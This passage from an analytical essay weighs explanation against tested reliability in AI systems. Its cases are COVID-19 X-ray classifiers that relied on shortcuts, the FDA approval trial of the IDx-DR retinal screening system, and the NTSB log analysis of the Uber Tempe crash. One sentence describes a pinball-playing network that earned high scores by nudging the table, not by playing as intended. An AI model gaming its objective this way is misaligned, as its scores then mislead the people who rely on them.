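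The first dataset followed the usual practice: all 408 positive X-rays came from an existing collection assembled from scientific publications and websites, and all 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, predicted the label perfectly. In the second dataset, both kinds of X-ray came from the Valencia region of Spain, though still from two separate collections.

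The networks did very well on new images from the first dataset, but on the second they lost half of their predictive performance, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fall from 1 to 0.75, for example, would remove half of a model's advantage over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on images from their own dataset and badly on others. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a dataset from one region to contain fewer shortcuts.

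They ruled out some other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it didn't arise just because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

Before using any explanations, the researchers already knew that the models were unfit for use in another hospital. Heatmaps then suggested why. Some highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope, but others highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image borders, or the shoulders.

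DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these suggestions by editing X-rays. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative patient's images raised the negative patient's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive patient's by 5.63. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the log-odds by 6.57. Each change was significantly larger than the typical effect of moving random patches of the same size. These are single examples, but they are better evidence than the heatmaps alone.

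The researchers' heatmap method is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. They justify it partly by claiming that such methods provably mark important pixels and no others. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out such a general guarantee, but the finding about the markers doesn't depend on that guarantee.

They also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs and often the markers and borders too. The classifiers usually gave the altered images the opposite label, so the changes together were enough to reverse the answer, but this doesn't show how much each one contributed.

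DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models on patients. Their case supports only a weaker claim, because a careful reader of the dataset's description could have predicted the problem before anyone trained a network. The positive and negative images had nothing in common except that they showed chests. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) extends this approach by testing the data directly. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. However, a clean result covers only the properties for which somebody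 has built a detective.

The researchers' better argument for explanations is that tests on outside data can miss shortcuts too. The patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would keep some of its accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If more men than women in a hospital had the disease, a network could score above chance without using any signs of the disease. The researchers infer that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That is plausible, since half of the performance disappeared on outside data and shortcuts may explain part of the rest, but they didn't measure how much shortcuts contributed to the remaining half.

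Plausible heatmaps do not rule out dataset bias. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a model by Bassi and Attux whose heatmaps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but experiments on other data still showed a bias in the dataset.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and it gives shortcut learning as a major reason.

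### An approved system that doesn't explain its results

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye, and the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, or that the images aren't good enough.

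*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main evidence. The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the company away from it until the trial ended. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients with another camera. Three expert readers graded these images without seeing the software's results.

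Full results were available for 819 participants, of whom 198 had more than mild disease:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom the system flagged) | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity (share of patients without it whom the system cleared) | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Share of patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | – |

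The results met both targets, but the lower end of the interval for sensitivity is below 85%. The trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75%, and established that it was. Most of the misses were among milder cases. The system flagged all the patients above a certain severity, including the 16 with the most advanced form of the disease.

An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point difference to the stricter reference images, the inexperienced operators and the less selective choice of patients. The laboratory result was accurate, but on its own it would have given the FDA the wrong idea of how the system performs in a clinic.

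Explanation played a small part, through the system's design. IDx-DR has detectors for the different lesions that eye doctors look for, such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Developers trained and validated each detector separately, and another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. This design is closer to Rudin's proposal to build understandable models than to a heatmap, although most of the detectors are themselves convolutional networks.

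The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, the agency's account of the decision, lists the software documents the company had to supply, including hazard analysis, requirements and traceability. The summary, which Innolitics' web page *IDx-DR* reproduces in full, says little about explanation. One sentence notes that the system can analyse features that matter to a retina specialist, while the clinical study takes up about three pages. The FDA's conditions for all later devices of this type cover performance in clinical tests, a full description of the algorithms, training, labelling and changes to the software, but don't require the device to explain its results.

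The lesion detectors could still have been useful for understanding errors. Specificity was lower in people under 65, and Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that the shinier retinas of younger people can look like fatty deposits. This could be tested by checking whether the detector for fatty deposits caused the false alarms. The system also flagged 13 of the 26 participants who had signs of a different eye disease, compared with 29% of participants overall. These people may have had retinopathy as well, or a detector may have misclassified one kind of yellow spot as another. Unlike the final result, the detectors' separate outputs would help to distinguish these possibilities.

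Abràmoff and colleagues also expect the design to reduce racial bias, because the lesions look the same in all ethnic groups. The trial found no significant effect of race on accuracy. But only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, and probably only a few of those had the disease, so the trial provides very little evidence about that group. The argument from the design therefore supports a claim that the trial had too little data to test.

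Later products have followed the same route. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database lists cleared devices from AEYE Health and Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) as "substantially equivalent" to an existing device. According to Innolitics, AEYE Health's system was cleared in November 2022. The supporting evidence came from studies of accuracy, consistency and ease of use. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work for the company, reports three such trials with over 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that Digital Diagnostics ran at eight clinics in 2023 after changing to a cheaper handheld camera. Repeating the trial was sensible because a new camera can affect a network in ways that are hard to predict.

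Patients and doctors also have some protection that doesn't depend on understanding the software. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that the maker of IDx-DR, rather than the clinician, accepts contractual liability for the system's results, and calls this arrangement exceptional.

Eye screening gives regulators an unusually complete example, whereas EASA's rules for machine learning in aviation are still drafts. Eye screening is also an easy case in some respects, because the camera is always the same model, the patient sits still, and the software can reject a bad image.

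### What the logs showed after the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, used the car's logs to determine how its software had classified her. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The classifications in the first eight rows below came from radar or lidar, so the case is more about perception software in general than about camera vision.

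The first eight rows combine the timelines in two NTSB reports, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and *Vehicle Automation Report*. The last row comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
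| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car detected Herzberg early enough and tracked her for more than four seconds, but didn't predict that she would cross its path. The logs and the software's design together explain this well. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It treated an unknown object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane.

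The design also explains why the car didn't brake hard. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software waited one second to guard against false alarms. If braking at that limit still could not prevent a collision after the wait, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, leaving the human operator to brake harder. The wait began with 1.2 seconds left, so it used up nearly all the remaining time.

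By a rough calculation, the car could probably have stopped in time if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly when it first classified her as a bicycle. At 45 mph, the car covered about 20 metres a second and needed about 42 metres to stop within its braking limits. It was about 52 metres away from her at that first classification, and about 24 metres away when the software predicted that she would enter its path.

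The logs don't show why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Streetsblog (2019) quotes NTSB's explanation that there was no crosswalk and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The crosswalk rule NTSB describes affects where the software expects a pedestrian to go, so it explains a wrong prediction for someone already classified as a pedestrian. It is less clear how the rule would make laser measurements of a person look like those of a vehicle.

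Investigators also cannot tell from one set of logs how widespread the error was. The software might have failed with anyone pushing a bicycle, or only from that angle at that distance. With the recorded sensor data and the original software, they could find out by removing the bicycle from the data, changing the angle and rerunning the classifier. An attribution method might suggest what to change first. EASA's recording objective would preserve data for this kind of work. In this case Uber supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded.

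The unanswered question of why the classification was wrong mattered less for preventing another crash than one might expect. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. These changes make the car safer when a classification is wrong, whatever the reason for the error.

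The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators. Explaining the classifier's outputs would not have uncovered those faults.

### Reliability or explanation as grounds for trust

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demonstrated reliability can justify using a medical system that nobody can explain. Medicine already works this way with some drugs, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argued that trust in an algorithm can rest on the reliability of the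 process behind it, which people can establish by validating it and looking at its record of use.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, published the same year, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that today's explanations can give false reassurance about individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

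People who want explanations reply that no test can cover every rare condition, and that a model can give right answers for reasons that won't always hold.

IDx-DR is the strongest example in favor of relying on tested performance. The FDA learned how often the system is wrong under conditions close to clinical use, which no heatmap could have shown. The COVID-19 models don't refute London's argument for tested reliability, because their high accuracy on images from the training sources never showed that they would be reliable in other hospitals. Anyone applying that argument would have required a test on outside data, which is how the models' failure was discovered.

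Shortcuts that outside tests miss are a harder problem for those who think tested performance can replace explanation. Suppose a COVID-19 model relies on the patient's position, because very ill patients have their X-rays taken differently from healthy ones. It could pass tests at five hospitals and fail when a sixth starts positioning everyone the same way. A better test would compare patients in the same position, but someone has to suspect first that position matters, and heatmaps that highlight the shoulders are one way to raise that suspicion.

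The comparison with drugs is also limited, because a drug acts on human bodies, which are broadly similar from one hospital to the next, whereas a model's shortcut depends on things that people can change quickly, such as a camera or the style of a marker. Lapuschkin and colleagues give an extreme example from a video game. A network that learned pinball from the screen scored higher than humans, but its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. It had learned to nudge the table so that the ball kept passing over a high-scoring switch. The scores were real, but they would fall if an update to the game penalised nudging.

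The argument about rare conditions depends on how rare they are and how much harm an error causes. If one patient in a thousand had an unusual retina that confused IDx-DR, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 819 participants had it. The FDA accepted some risk of missed cases partly because the disease usually develops slowly and patients are supposed to return for further screening. This reasoning holds only because the disease becomes easier to detect as it progresses. An immediate second test would usually repeat the first one's mistake, since repeated examinations of the same patients in a separate study gave the same result 99.6% of the time.

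A landing aid may have no chance to correct an error. If a system runs for $T$ hours without a failure, and failures occur at a constant rate, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/T$ per hour. In the taxiing example from Boniol and colleagues, the limit is 10⁻⁴ undetected errors per flight hour, so showing that a system meets it would take 30,000 hours without such an error. That is expensive but feasible. The limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures would require three billion hours, which 10,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a century to complete. The count would have to start again after any retraining.

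For the most critical functions, testing the network as a whole can't demonstrate the required reliability. Explanations can't demonstrate it either, because they don't produce a failure rate. Engineers normally handle such requirements by adding independent safeguards, so that a single error doesn't cause a crash. Uber had switched off one such safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking, while its own system was driving.

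Testing could have covered the situation that led to the Tempe crash, though people sometimes cite it as too rare to test. Someone crossing a city street away from a crosswalk is an ordinary event, and the designers could have written a test case for it without any explanation of the network.

Ghassemi and her co-authors are right that heatmaps can give false reassurance, at least in these cases. The model by Bassi and Attux had sensible heatmaps even though its dataset was biased, and experts looked at the aeroplane heatmaps without noticing the padding. But the same methods uncovered the copyright tag, which nobody had thought to look for and ordinary testing had missed. False reassurance is a good reason to reject heatmaps as proof that a network is sound, but not to stop developers from using them to find faults.

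Reliability can cause false reassurance too. The Tempe operator was on her second lap of a familiar route, and the car had been in autonomous mode for about 19 minutes. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. London's argument concerns whether a system deserves trust, but the people who supervise an imperfect system may still trust it more than its record justifies.
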